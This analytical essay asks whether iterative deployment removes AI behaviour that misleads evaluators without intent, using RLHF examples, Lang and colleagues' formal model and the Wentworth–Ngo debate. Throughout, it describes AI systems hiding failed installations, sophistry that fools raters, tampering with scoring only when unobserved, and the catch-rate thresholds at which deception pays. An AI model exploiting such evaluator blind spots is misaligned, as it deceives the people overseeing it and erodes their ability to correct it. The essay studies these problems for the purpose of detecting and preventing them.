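# Can iterative deployment correct AI behaviour that misleads evaluators without intent?

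## What it means to mislead an evaluator without intent

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object. People watched pairs of video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The trained hand placed itself between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be holding it.

Nobody designed the simulated hand to fool anyone, and the software that moves it has no concept of a viewer. The software put the hand in that position because doing so won approval. The same can happen with a chatbot or a coding assistant. Wherever training rewards output that an *evaluator* (a person, a test suite or another AI model) approves, it can favour output that looks good over output that actually is.

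One remedy is *iterative deployment*, in which developers release a system, observe what goes wrong, repair it and release it again. Researchers disagree about how well this works when the fault is that the system misleads its evaluators. Optimists expect the behaviour to disappear once the evaluation improves, because the model has no plan for getting around the improvement. Pessimists expect the behaviour to be hard to see, to grow with *optimisation pressure* (how hard training searches for high-scoring behaviour) and to return wherever evaluators are still weak.

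### From ratings to a training score

The hand was a product of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers have since adopted widely for training chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe it as three processes that run side by side. The model acts and so produces behaviour to look at. A person then watches two clips of that behaviour, each a second or two long, and says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible. Finally a second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these verdicts by giving each clip a score r. It puts the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B at

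P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two clips with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives A a chance of about 88%. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores until the predictions match the recorded verdicts as closely as possible. Training then pushes the model towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly, the new behaviour supplies new clips, and the process repeats.

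The reward model saves human time. OpenAI taught a simulated figure to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons between clips, which took a person less than an hour. The figure went through about 70 hours of simulated practice, more than anyone could have rated by hand. The steps are much the same for language models, except that people compare answers, essays or programs instead of clips.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random errors average out over many comparisons, but the fitting procedure cannot distinguish an error that most people make in the same direction from a preference. If viewers consistently mistake a hand in front of an object for a hand around it, the reward model learns to reward placing the hand in front of the object.

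### Three rewards and two gaps

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are often all called "reward". The *true reward* is what the developers want, such as correct answers. *Human judgement* is what people approve when they have limited time and the usual blind spots. The *proxy reward* is the score that training optimises, usually the output of a reward model.

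Their programming task shows how the three relate. A program earned the true reward if it passed every test in a set that people had written without a time limit, 34 tests on average. Human judgement came from students with Python experience, who had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Wen and colleagues had observed that such students mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own, so they gave the proxy reward to any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. The proxy correlated with the students' verdicts more strongly (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49), and almost as strongly as the students' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). Training on the proxy therefore pulls a model towards programs that people approve, and towards correct programs only as far as people can tell which ones are correct.

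A model can score well on a proxy for human judgement while producing results that people would judge to be poor. Earlier researchers trained a summariser on ROUGE, an automatic measure of how far a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, and got high-scoring text that was barely readable. Another group trained a model to steer a boat in a video game, and the boat circled and hit the same target over and over. Anyone who looks at such results can see that they are bad and reject them.

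The gap between human judgement and the true reward is harder for training to exploit, as Wen and colleagues point out, because training optimises the model against a proxy rather than directly against people's judgement of the finished output. Whatever fools the proxy must also fool people. This happens when the proxy is a reward model that has learned people's own weaknesses. If readers fall for confident rhetoric, a reward model fitted to their ratings will score rhetoric highly, and text that satisfies the reward model will also satisfy readers. The result is *sophistry*, in which the model gets better at convincing evaluators that an answer is right without getting better at being right. Wen and colleagues reported finding this in their experiments. Spot checks, which expose an unreadable summary at once, may miss sophistry because the developers who read the samples can be fooled in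 the same way.

### Deception without an intention to deceive

Philosophers have traditionally reserved the word "deception" for cases where someone intends to mislead. Krstić (2023) explains in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* that they do so because a definition has to exclude accidents. If a father wrongly believes the keys are on the desk and tells his son so, he misleads the boy but doesn't deceive him, apparently because he didn't intend to mislead him.

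Krstić instead proposes to distinguish deception from mistakes by the function of the behaviour. The function of a trait is whatever it did in the past that explains why it spread or persisted. A hog-nosed snake forms no intention when it plays dead, but it still deceives predators, because playing dead persisted by misleading them. A monkey that gives a leopard alarm after mistaking a bush for a leopard has only made a mistake. This account of function also covers learning within a single life, where conditioning strengthens some connections in a brain and lets others fade. Krstić writes about people and animals, but RLHF fits the pattern closely. Training keeps whatever earned approval, so if a behaviour earned approval by misleading evaluators, it persisted because it misled them.

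Most work on AI has taken the same approach. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and leaves open whether AI systems have beliefs or goals at all. This broad definition covers language models that repeat common misconceptions because they learned to imitate text containing them, even though no evaluator is involved. *Intentless deception* is the narrower case of behaviour that misleads an evaluator and that training selected because it earns approval, without the model representing the aim of misleading. It includes sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests) when raters' approval produced the flattery and no such aim lies behind it.

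Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn the definition of Park and colleagues into mathematics. For any course of events, let G be its true value and G_obs the value that a person would estimate from the part they can see. The overestimation error is

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

so it is zero unless the estimate is too high. A model shows *deceptive inflation* if it meets two conditions in comparison with the model that would serve the person best: its average overestimation error is larger, and it looks better to the person. Their running example is an assistant that installs software. When an installation fails, the assistant can send the error messages to a place where nobody reads them. A person who sees a clean log and takes it as a good sign will rate the hidden failure above the visible one, and RLHF will then reinforce the hiding.

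Neither condition refers to anything inside the model. Scott Emmons, one of Lang's co-authors, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that this was deliberate. The definition covers behaviour learned by trial and error, whether or not the system can reason about what a person believes. They also discussed an awkward case in which an owner sees a robot open a fridge door and, for some odd reason, concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. Taken alone, that is the owner's mistake, but it becomes the kind of deception Emmons has in mind once the owner's approval trains the robot to keep opening the fridge.

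One way to check whether approval rested on a false belief is to tell the evaluator what was hidden. Instead of relying on intentions, which it calls "notoriously hard to establish", *Domain-independent deception* asks whether the target would still comply after learning of the manipulation. For RLHF, the equivalent test is to show the rater the hidden error messages and see whether the rating falls.

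### Strategic deception, and how one might tell

*Strategic deception* is misleading behaviour that a model chooses because it represents the false belief it will cause and what it gains from that belief. This definition can be hard to apply. Cicero, a system that Meta built to play the alliance game Diplomacy, once agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised to defend England there, and then told Germany that the attack could go ahead. Park and colleagues call this premeditated, because Cicero made the promise after planning to break it. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* instead cites Cicero as an example of a system that can come to hide information without an explicit model of the opponent.

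Wen and colleagues use the term "U-Sophistry", where U stands for "unintended", to mean unintended by the developers. They contrast it with misleading behaviour that researchers induced on purpose, through special prompts, doctored training data or rewards built to be exploited. Whether developers wanted a behaviour is a separate question from whether the model represents an aim. A model could come to plan its deceptions although nobody wanted it to, and a model that researchers deliberately trained to write faulty code might do so by rote. The finding that sophistry arises under ordinary training therefore does not settle whether the model intends to mislead.

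In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a behavioural test that could provide evidence of intent. An agent intended an outcome if, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway, another action would have been just as good for the agent. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he had been going to receive it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would have lit the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed some other way.

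For a model that supports wrong answers with invented statistics, the test would be to tell it that the reader already accepts the answer. If it then drops the statistics, that suggests they were there to persuade; if it keeps them, they look more like a habit left over from training. The first inference is shaky, though. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) gives the example of GPT-4 telling a user with a heart attack to call an ambulance. If its advice changes once the user says that one is on the way, GPT-4 counts as having intended the user to call. But a model might equally change its advice because it learned from ordinary text that people do not repeat advice someone has already followed. Ward and colleagues equate the behavioural test with intention in the fuller sense only for agents that are optimal across a wide range of circumstances and that adapt only when they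 benefit, and few would describe a language model that way.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations with a small classifier called a probe. Earlier work had used one to detect faulty programs from a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, with a score of 99.3% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing. The model may have carried no internal mark of deceiving anyone, or the probe may have been detecting the wrong mark, so the result is weak evidence for or against intent.

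An explicit plan to mislead the evaluator in a model's written reasoning would be strong evidence of strategic deception, but the absence of a plan is much weaker evidence against it, because models' explanations often fail to reflect what drove their answers. Park and colleagues mention a model that gave elaborate reasons for naming a crime suspect when measurements showed that it was choosing by race. The strongest sign of strategic deception would probably be a change in behaviour when the model merely learns of a new check, before any retraining. A habit that training selected under the old checks would be unlikely to change on that news alone.

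### The correction loop

For misleading behaviour, iterative deployment comes down to six steps, which the software-installing assistant can illustrate.

1. Release: the developers put the assistant into use.
2. Notice: someone finds that work with good ratings was bad, perhaps because a user tries to run the software and it isn't there.
3. Diagnose: the developers work out what the raters wrongly believed and why. The log was clean because the error messages had gone elsewhere.
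4. Repair: they change the evaluation so that it catches the behaviour it used to reward, for instance by showing raters every command along with the log.
5. Retrain: they collect new ratings and train the assistant on them.
6. Check: they test whether the behaviour has gone, using some measure that the old trick cannot fool.

RLHF already contains a smaller loop, in which people keep rating new behaviour as the model changes. This loop closes the gap between the proxy and human judgement. If the reward model starts to score gibberish highly, people mark the gibberish down, and the reward model is refitted to their ratings. The loop does not narrow the gap between human judgement and the true reward, because the raters themselves are mistaken. Only the larger loop can do that, and it needs information from outside the ratings, such as a program crashing in use, a review by an expert with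 no time limit, or a second camera angle. Without such information, the developers may never reach the second step, and the sixth may give a false pass.

### Three meanings of "corrected"

Suppose the developers complete one round of iterative deployment and say they have corrected the fault. They may mean only that the assistant no longer hides error messages in that particular place. OpenAI made a similarly limited claim about the robot hand when it wrote that it had addressed "this particular problem" by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth.

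They may be making the much larger claim that the whole class of behaviour is gone, so that the assistant no longer makes failed installations look successful by any method. But raters who can now see every command may still not open the files those commands create, and the assistant could earn approval with a dummy file that has the right name, as it used to with a clean log. This outcome is called *relocation*, where another behaviour that the repaired evaluation still misses replaces the old one.

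Or they may mean that people catch the problem before it does serious harm, even if the behaviour persists or comes back in new forms. A fake installation that wastes a user's afternoon meets this standard, but one in a hospital's backup system might not be noticed until somebody needs the backup.

Each claim needs different evidence. Repeating the original test can show that one instance of the behaviour is gone. Showing that the whole class is gone requires training hard against the repaired evaluation and looking for anything else that gets past it. The claim about harm depends on records of how long detection took and what happened before then.

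## The case for easy correction and the case against it

The optimists' case starts from the absence of a plan, and it comes down to four premises:

1. Testing doesn't change the behaviour. A model that misleads out of habit does so whether or not anyone is checking.
2. The model holds nothing back, because it has no aim that concealment would serve.
3. A better test will therefore expose the fault.
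4. Retraining on the better test will remove it.

Lack of intent strongly supports the claims about testing and concealment, but an unintended habit can still appear in some settings and not others. A coding assistant that learned to fake results on long jobs may do honest work in a short test, even if it has no notion that it is being tested. Lack of intent is not enough to support the claims about better tests and retraining. Someone must also work out what a better test would be, and retraining must improve the work itself rather than teach the assistant a new way to make bad work look good.

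### Who expects correction to be easy

Few people defend all four premises outright. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) perhaps comes closest. The report is mainly about "schemers", models that understand their own training and perform well in it to gain power later. A schemer would deliberately pass a test of its motives. Carlsmith contrasts it with a model that developers train to help scientists, but that learns to follow its own curiosity even when doing so is harmful or dishonest. If this model cares only about the task at hand, it will take any chance to indulge its curiosity, even when it knows that the test will score it badly. Later training may change the model, but it doesn't care whether that happens. Carlsmith concludes that models that aren't gaming their training will plausibly be "reasonably responsive to tests for mundane misalignment".

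He attaches several conditions. People still have to work out which tests to run and be willing to pay for them, and covering enough situations may be expensive. What sort of model retraining produces is also an open question, and he allows that it could be a schemer. His aim is to rank dangers, and he considers schemers the worst. He compares software written to impress a naive supervisor, which may have bugs, with software written to embezzle money without the supervisor noticing. A weak supervisor can miss both the bugs and the embezzlement, but the bugs don't serve a goal.

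The curiosity example fits intentless deception less well than it appears to. In Carlsmith's test, the tester can recognise the harmful or dishonest act when it happens. A model that misleads its evaluators out of habit also acts in plain view, but they can still miss the fault because they have been approving exactly that kind of behaviour. Carlsmith's argument gives good reason to think that a competent test will work, but it doesn't settle whether anyone will have one.

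Developers make a different claim, that they learn what to test by releasing systems. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes AI progress as a continuous series of systems, with developers learning from each how to make the next one safe. On that view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". About two years after opening its models to outside developers in June 2020, OpenAI had similarly written that deployment taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. But OpenAI also cautions against assuming "alignment by default", and calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones.

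The more recent *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one full cycle of iterative deployment. Staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. It reports that doing better on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use, but gives no figures. The case supports the claim that deployment reveals failures that tests miss. It is weaker evidence about deception without intent, because people could recognise these actions as unwanted once they saw them, whereas in the hard cases the work looks fine.

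There is also an argument from incentives. Holden Karnofsky writes in *Success without dignity* that danger is likely by default but not assured, and that much depends on how accurately training rewards what developers want. The danger grows with how much a model can gain by deceiving its supervisors. But AI companies have reasons besides fear of catastrophe to invest in accurate rewards. One is presumably that customers dislike products that only seem to work.

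### Hiding without anyone trying to hide

The best-known statement of the opposite view is *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) by John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The developers fix some bugs, but they can also earn the bonus by making the program fail silently, so more and more problems go unreported. The dashboard shows fewer errors while the customers' experience stays the same and then probably gets worse.

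Wentworth thinks RLHF works the same way, because it selects for behaviour that falls where people systematically overlook problems. His example is the robot hand. Nobody has to conceal anything deliberately, since even in human organisations, he writes, "selection pressure suffices". The model doesn't need to be very capable either, so the argument applies fully to deception without intent. If he is right, the model's lack of a plan doesn't make the fault easy to find.

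The failure occurs at the step of the correction loop where someone should notice a problem, because the training that removed the visible faults also removed the warning signs. In one version, which Wentworth considers especially likely, a company sees some problems in advance, trains them away without fixing the root cause, and ends up with problems that are no longer easy to notice.

His other examples concern later steps in the loop. Suppose that an AI model designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised, and nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered truthfully if asked, but testing how well the generator produces power doesn't raise the question. The historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but caused damage that showed up only after decades of widespread use. And if developers bring in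 experts as better evaluators, they have to pick the experts. Someone who knows little about software has trouble telling good engineers from bad ones, so this choice can go wrong for the same reason the original evaluation did.

One objection is that real organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, and civilisation has survived. Wentworth agrees that they do, but replies that hidden problems often come out only after a disaster, and that with twentieth-century capabilities it was hard for any disaster to wipe out humanity. That reply concerns extinction, and a reader who cares about ordinary reliability could draw a milder lesson from the same facts. Organisations conceal a good deal and still correct many of their mistakes, because someone outside the reporting line (in the executive's case, the customers) eventually suffers from them and complains.

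### When repairs outgrow the people making them

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, describes a slower kind of failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. Trial and error isn't enough to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows which attempts succeeded. Machine learning widens the gap between the two kinds of goal by making it easy to search through enormous numbers of strategies for those that achieve easily measured goals.

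People will respond by building proxies for what they care about, and those proxies will diverge from what they are meant to measure. A police force that optimises for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security will at first make people somewhat safer, but eventually it will improve those measures by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.

Christiano expects repairs to work "for a while", as people recognise the problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions against manipulation. As the systems grow more complex, however, that job becomes too hard for people to reason through, and they have to make repairs by trial and error. They then need a measure of whether a repair was good, and that measure is another proxy, so repairs continue but the process has the same fault as the thing it is supposed to fix. This would happen, for example, if a safety team relied on AI models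 to propose better tests and kept the proposals that looked most convincing.

This is mostly an argument about institutions over many years, and it includes no estimate of how long successful repair will last. Christiano is much less pessimistic than the scenario might suggest. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, but stressed that he had made the number up.

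### Does RLHF fix problems or hide them?

Wentworth divided the future into worlds where iterative design works and worlds where it doesn't, and advised people to concentrate on the latter. In the comments on *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the researcher Richard Ngo called this a false dichotomy. Ngo argued that RLHF does "some work towards fixing the problem and some work towards hiding the problem", and that if iterative design can work better or worse, RLHF may make it work well enough for survival. Ngo tended to think that RLHF would help "if not overused", which concedes that it may hide more of the problem relative to what it fixes as developers apply more of it.

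Wentworth answered that companies will solve any problem RLHF can solve, even without help from safety researchers. Customers already notice faults, engineers file bugs, and firms collect the bad cases and train the model to avoid them. Ngo pointed to intermediate cases, where RLHF works only because of extensive earlier research, or where it fails but reveals a failure early enough for somebody to find a better method. Wentworth thought such cases too rare to matter. When Ngo pressed him, he clarified that he thought iterative design would almost certainly fail to align human-level AI, and that if he was wrong, ordinary engineering would probably be enough. Ngo observed that Wentworth was relying on an argument from Christiano, who considers the problem far less severe, for more confidence than it can justify.

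Much of this is about where researchers should spend their time, so a developer with a faulty product can ignore it. On the point that matters for correction, Wentworth agrees with Ngo, granting in his essay that RLHF will probably fix some problems in the short term. They differ on which faults to count. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which raters would notice 60. Training removes 45 of those and turns the other 15 into versions that raters miss. Ngo would emphasise that the total has fallen from 100 to 55, while Wentworth would emphasise that the number raters miss has risen from 40 to 55.

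Ngo seems right that success is a matter of degree, at least for misleading behaviour in products, where a lower rate of faked results is better. But the degree of success also depends on how long the remaining faults stay hidden.

Wentworth and the writer Max Harms later had a similar argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* about whether careful iteration could turn a fairly powerful AI that mostly accepts correction into one that reliably does. Both thought the attempt would probably fail. Wentworth was sure of it, while Harms put the chance of success at roughly 11%, after allowing for sudden jumps in capability, deception and confusion about the goal. Harms expected an AI trained to accept correction to look for flaws in its own thinking. Wentworth objected that training can reward only output that sounds like the result of such a search, and that producing this output may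 well be easier than doing the search.

Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A teacher can't see understanding directly, but harder questions, close supervision and essays on the principles all provide evidence of it. Wentworth was unpersuaded, because he thinks people who rely on indirect measurements are usually mistaken about what they are measuring. But he accepted that market feedback can work where a fair share of customers can recognise problems. This narrows the dispute considerably, since enough customers will notice when a program crashes. Too few may notice a subtle omission in a medical summary or a flaw in research that only an expert could find.

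### A fixed model and a process that searches

People sometimes call deception without intent "non-adaptive", but whether that is true depends on what they are describing. A trained model with fixed weights doesn't develop a new way to mislead evaluators when developers introduce a new test, so the software-installing assistant will keep hiding error messages even though raters can now see every command.

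Retraining, however, searches again for whatever raters approve under the new rules, and it can find a way around those rules even if the model doesn't understand them. The outcome depends on how often raters approve each behaviour. Suppose they approve an openly reported failure 10% of the time, and hiding error messages used to win approval 80% of the time. Once raters can see the commands, hiding the messages wins approval only 5% of the time, less often than reporting the failure, so retraining will tend to remove it. But if a dummy file with the right name would still win approval half the time, training will favour the dummy file over the honest report as soon as the assistant starts producing one.

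So the repair only has to make honesty more rewarding than the best trick that training can find. Developers can do that by catching more dummy files or by rewarding honest reports of failure more generously. If raters approved such reports 60% of the time, honesty would earn more reward than the dummy file, even though the file still fools half of them. This supports the optimists' case, because it doesn't require evaluators to become infallible.

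The pessimists can reply that "the best trick that training can find" depends on what the model tries, because training can strengthen only behaviour that occurs. A weak model in a short run may never try the dummy file, and the repair will then look complete. With more attempts, or a more capable model that produces a wider range of behaviour, a trick that scores better than honesty becomes more likely to appear.

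### Measuring with a test and training on it

The optimists' argument also does not distinguish between two uses of a better test. Suppose the developers hire experts who inspect each installation for an hour. If the developers use the experts only to measure, they learn how often the current assistant fakes its results. Training never selected the assistant to satisfy those experts, so their verdicts are as trustworthy as their skill allows.

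If the developers train on the experts' verdicts instead, a good score afterwards becomes ambiguous. The assistant may have stopped faking installations, or it may have learned to fake them in ways the experts overlook. The same experts can't tell which, because a trick that fooled them during training will fool them again. The developers need a check that they haven't used in training, and each time they train on such a check they need another. Even a test kept out of training becomes less reliable if they keep adjusting the model until it passes, because they are then selecting for passing the test, although far more weakly than training would. The behaviour that OpenAI reports from actual use is therefore better evidence than its model's improved scores on the new evaluations alone.

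Carlsmith raises another hazard for models that do understand their situation. Suppose a test catches a model that cares about its reward trying to tamper with the scoring. If developers simply train the tampering out, the model might learn to tamper only when it expects nobody to find out later. That would be strategic deception, since the model would be acting on what it expects people to discover. An optimist who relies on the absence of intent therefore has to show that intent is still absent after this training.

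### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect a good test to catch the old behaviour in the existing model, and both expect retraining to reduce that particular behaviour. Evidence that this happens is easy to collect but does little to show which side is right.

The two views differ on what happens after a repair removes one misleading behaviour. If correction is easy, the total rate of misleading output should fall, including on checks that training never used. If correction is hard, other misleading behaviour should often replace the old one, so the total should fall by less than the old behaviour's rate, or not at all.

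The optimists should expect usual evaluators and a more thorough audit to both find fewer faults over time. The pessimists expect fewer complaints from the usual evaluators without a matching improvement in the audit. One way to measure this gap is the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as right. If that rate rises during training, the remaining errors have become harder to see, even if there are fewer of them.

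Pessimists expect more optimisation to make things worse, because a longer or more capable search finds more of what evaluators miss. Optimists can accept this for an evaluation that nobody repairs, and Ngo more or less does so in the proviso about overuse. But their case requires a repaired evaluation to stay reliable when developers train harder against it. Testing this means comparing weak and strong optimisation after a repair, which few people would think to do if the fault seemed to have gone.

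Predictions about recurrence are the hardest to test. Optimists expect lessons to carry over to new tasks and new models, or at least expect each new repair to take about as much work as the last. Pessimists expect the behaviour to return wherever evaluators are weak, such as on long tasks or in subjects they don't know. But Christiano's account also predicts a series of successful repairs at first, while people can still understand what went wrong. Both sides therefore expect success on simple tasks with well-informed evaluators. The cases that could help show which side is right are those where evaluators can barely judge the work, or can't judge it at all.

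## Mathematical models of training under a fallible evaluator

Whether retraining removes a misleading behaviour depends on how often evaluators catch it and how much it loses when they do. Suppose that raters score answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer earns 6. A deceptive answer earns 6.5 if nobody catches it, because it looks slightly better than honest work, and 1 if the rater does catch it. If the deception succeeds with probability p, its average score is

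6.5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5.5p

This exceeds 6 only if p is greater than 10/11, or about 91%. Deception is therefore advantageous when raters catch it less than about 9% of the time.

After enough training, the model will deceive on the kinds of input where raters catch less than 9% of deceptions and answer honestly on the rest. The change could therefore be abrupt. A small rise in how often deceptions would succeed, from 90% to 92%, is enough for a model to learn to attempt them always instead of never. Success rates differ between inputs, so the overall rate of deception should rise more smoothly, but developers may still see few clumsy attempts before they see competent ones.

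However, the threshold depends heavily on the scores. A score of 1 is a plausible punishment for something blatant, such as an invented source. If a rater takes the fault for an honest mistake and gives it a 4, deception earns a higher average score than honesty at any success rate above 80%. Milder forms of deception should then appear while raters are still catching as many as a fifth of cases, which gives developers some warning. The threshold is much lower on hard tasks. If the model can't do the work and an honest admission of failure earns only 2, deception has the higher average score whenever it succeeds more than 18% of the time.

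### Why counting incidents can overstate an improvement

The threshold makes it harder to judge a repair by the number of incidents. In a hypothetical example, a model handles two groups of 100 inputs, and raters would catch 8% of deceptions in the first group and 2% in the second. Both rates are below the 9% threshold, so training makes all 200 outputs deceptive. Raters catch only 10 of them, 8 in the first group and 2 in the second.

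The developers study these incidents, most of which come from the first group, and repair the evaluation so that raters catch 24% of deceptions there. A deceptive answer in that group now earns 5.18 on average, less than the 6 that an honest answer earns. Retraining makes all 100 of the first group's outputs honest, while the second group stays as it was.

| | Before the repair | After repair and retraining | Change |
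|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive outputs | 200 | 100 | −50% |
| Deceptive outputs that raters catch | 10 | 2 | −80% |

The repair succeeds in halving the number of deceptions, but the incident count makes the improvement look much larger because raters caught one in 20 deceptions before the repair and catch only one in 50 afterwards. A developer who assumed the old detection rate still held would estimate that 40 deceptions remained, when the true number is 100.

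The count is misleading because developers repair what they notice, which is the part that was easiest to catch. If they had repaired the second group instead, deceptions would also have fallen by half, but incidents would have fallen only from 10 to 8. A good repair can also make the count look worse at first, because raters catch 24 deceptions in the first group instead of 8 between the repair and the retraining.

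The example also assumes that retraining makes the first group honest. Suppose retraining instead leads to a new trick in that group that raters catch only 3% of the time. Incidents then fall from 10 to 5, but all 200 outputs are still deceptive.

### An evaluator who sees only part of the work

The calculation so far takes the catch rates as given. Lang and colleagues start earlier and study what training does when the rater sees only part of what happened, such as the log of an installation but not the commands behind it. The rater knows the view is incomplete. For each log, the rater assigns a probability to each possibility that could have produced it, then averages their values, weighted by those probabilities. This average is the G_obs of the first section. The rater then compares two logs using the usual RLHF formula, with these averages in place of the true values.

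The training software, however, processes the rater's comparisons as if the rater had seen everything. From enough comparisons it learns G_obs and uses it as the true value. Training then pushes the assistant to maximise average G_obs, which Lang and colleagues call J_obs, although the developers wanted to maximise the average true value, J.

One possible result is deceptive inflation, in which the assistant looks better than the best one would and the rater overestimates it more. Lang and colleagues also define a second failure, *overjustification*, using the underestimation error

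E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

which measures how far the rater's estimate falls short of the truth. An assistant overjustifies if the rater underestimates it less than the best assistant, and it does worse work. Their illustration is a PhD student who has one hour a week with a supervisor. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the time to plan, but instead spends the full hour going over what is already done. The supervisor ends up better informed and the research suffers.

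The main theorem assumes that what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, that the developers have unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the behaviour with the highest J_obs. Under these assumptions, if no behaviour both looks best to the rater and is best, the trained assistant must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any course of events, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so subtracting one from the other gives the gap between appearance and truth: E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. Averaging over everything the assistant does gives

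average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

The trained assistant has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best assistant, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must be larger too, so the rater must overestimate the trained assistant more than the best one, or underestimate it less.

The theorem mostly classifies what results when there is a gap between what looks best to the evaluator and what is best. It doesn't show how often such a gap arises or how large it is. An overestimate also isn't always a sign of harm. In one of the paper's smaller examples, the rater overrates an action that is still the best one available.

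Still, the same accounting helps interpret experiments. When answers are either right or wrong and raters either accept or reject them, the average overestimation error is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. Dividing it by the share that are wrong gives the false positive rate. If training raises approval without making more answers right, raters must be accepting more wrong answers or rejecting fewer right ones. The first is sophistry, while the second may only mean that the model has learned to explain right answers better.

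### The assistant that hides error messages

The software-installing assistant is a practical example of the theorem. In the paper's version, it installs the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 point to the user. It can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. If the assistant suppresses the error messages and the installation fails, the user loses a further r points, where r represents how much people dislike hidden failures.

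A successful installation always leaves a message in the log. If the log mentions only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the errors. Let s be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure on seeing such a log. The rater then values the log at 1 − s(5 + r), whereas an openly reported failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the errors looks better than reporting them if

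s < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, a rater gives the silent log the higher rating whenever their suspicion that the assistant hid a failure is below 83%. They can think a hidden failure more likely than not and still rate the silent log higher, because the other log shows a failure for certain. If people disliked hidden failures more strongly, so that r = 20, a suspicion of just over 20% would be enough for the honest log to get the higher rating.

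The table works out the average values for two settings that Lang and colleagues simulated, both with r = 1.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant ... | True value (CUDA works 50% of the time, suspicion 50%) | Apparent value | True value (CUDA works 10% of the time, suspicion 90%) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
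| tries CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The first setting produces deceptive inflation. The assistant should try to install CUDA with errors visible, but training selects for hiding them because that looks better. The second setting produces overjustification. CUDA will probably fail to install, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But to a suspicious rater, stopping looks like a hidden failure, so to show that it has nothing to hide, the assistant attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten.

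The simulated assistants behaved as the table predicts. When Lang and colleagues varied the suspicion and the penalty, the assistants switched from hiding to honest reporting at exactly the values given by the formula. The simulations confirm the algebra, but they were tiny and used an artificial rater, so they provide little evidence about language models.

Making raters more suspicious therefore has side effects. In conversation with Filan, Emmons agreed that overjustification can be seen as a drawback of caution. Filan suggested that someone designing the next version of a system might welcome it, since the assistant is making an effort to show what it is doing. This seems right for iterative deployment. A log full of failed installations gives people something to complain about, unlike a silent log, so developers who make their raters too suspicious will probably discover the mistake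 sooner than developers who leave them too trusting.

Sometimes, though, no level of suspicion in the rater produces the right behaviour. In the paper's second example, the assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work, and the default settings report only errors. A log that mentions only Python could mean that NumPy installed quietly or that the assistant never tried to install it. Suppose that NumPy installs successfully half the time and the user loses a point from seeing a long log. Training then teaches the assistant to skip NumPy if the rater gives the quiet installation a probability above 30%, and to produce the long log if the probability is below 30%. It never teaches the assistant to install NumPy with the default settings, which is what the user wants, because skipping the installation produces the same log as a success, with no risk of a visible error.

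### Giving the evaluator more to see

In this framework, a rater who sees everything relevant estimates values correctly, and the problem disappears. In the CUDA example, seeing the commands is enough, because raters can then tell an assistant that stopped from one that failed and hid the errors. They value the hidden failure at −5 (with r = 1) and the open failure at −4, so they prefer the open failure whatever they suspected beforehand. They also give the correct value to stopping after the drivers, so showing them the commands removes overjustification too.

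This favours the optimists, and it is the practical lesson Emmons drew when he spoke to Filan. Developers can build tools that let raters inspect what an assistant did on a computer or on the internet. These tools take time to program and make rating slower, but they improve the feedback.

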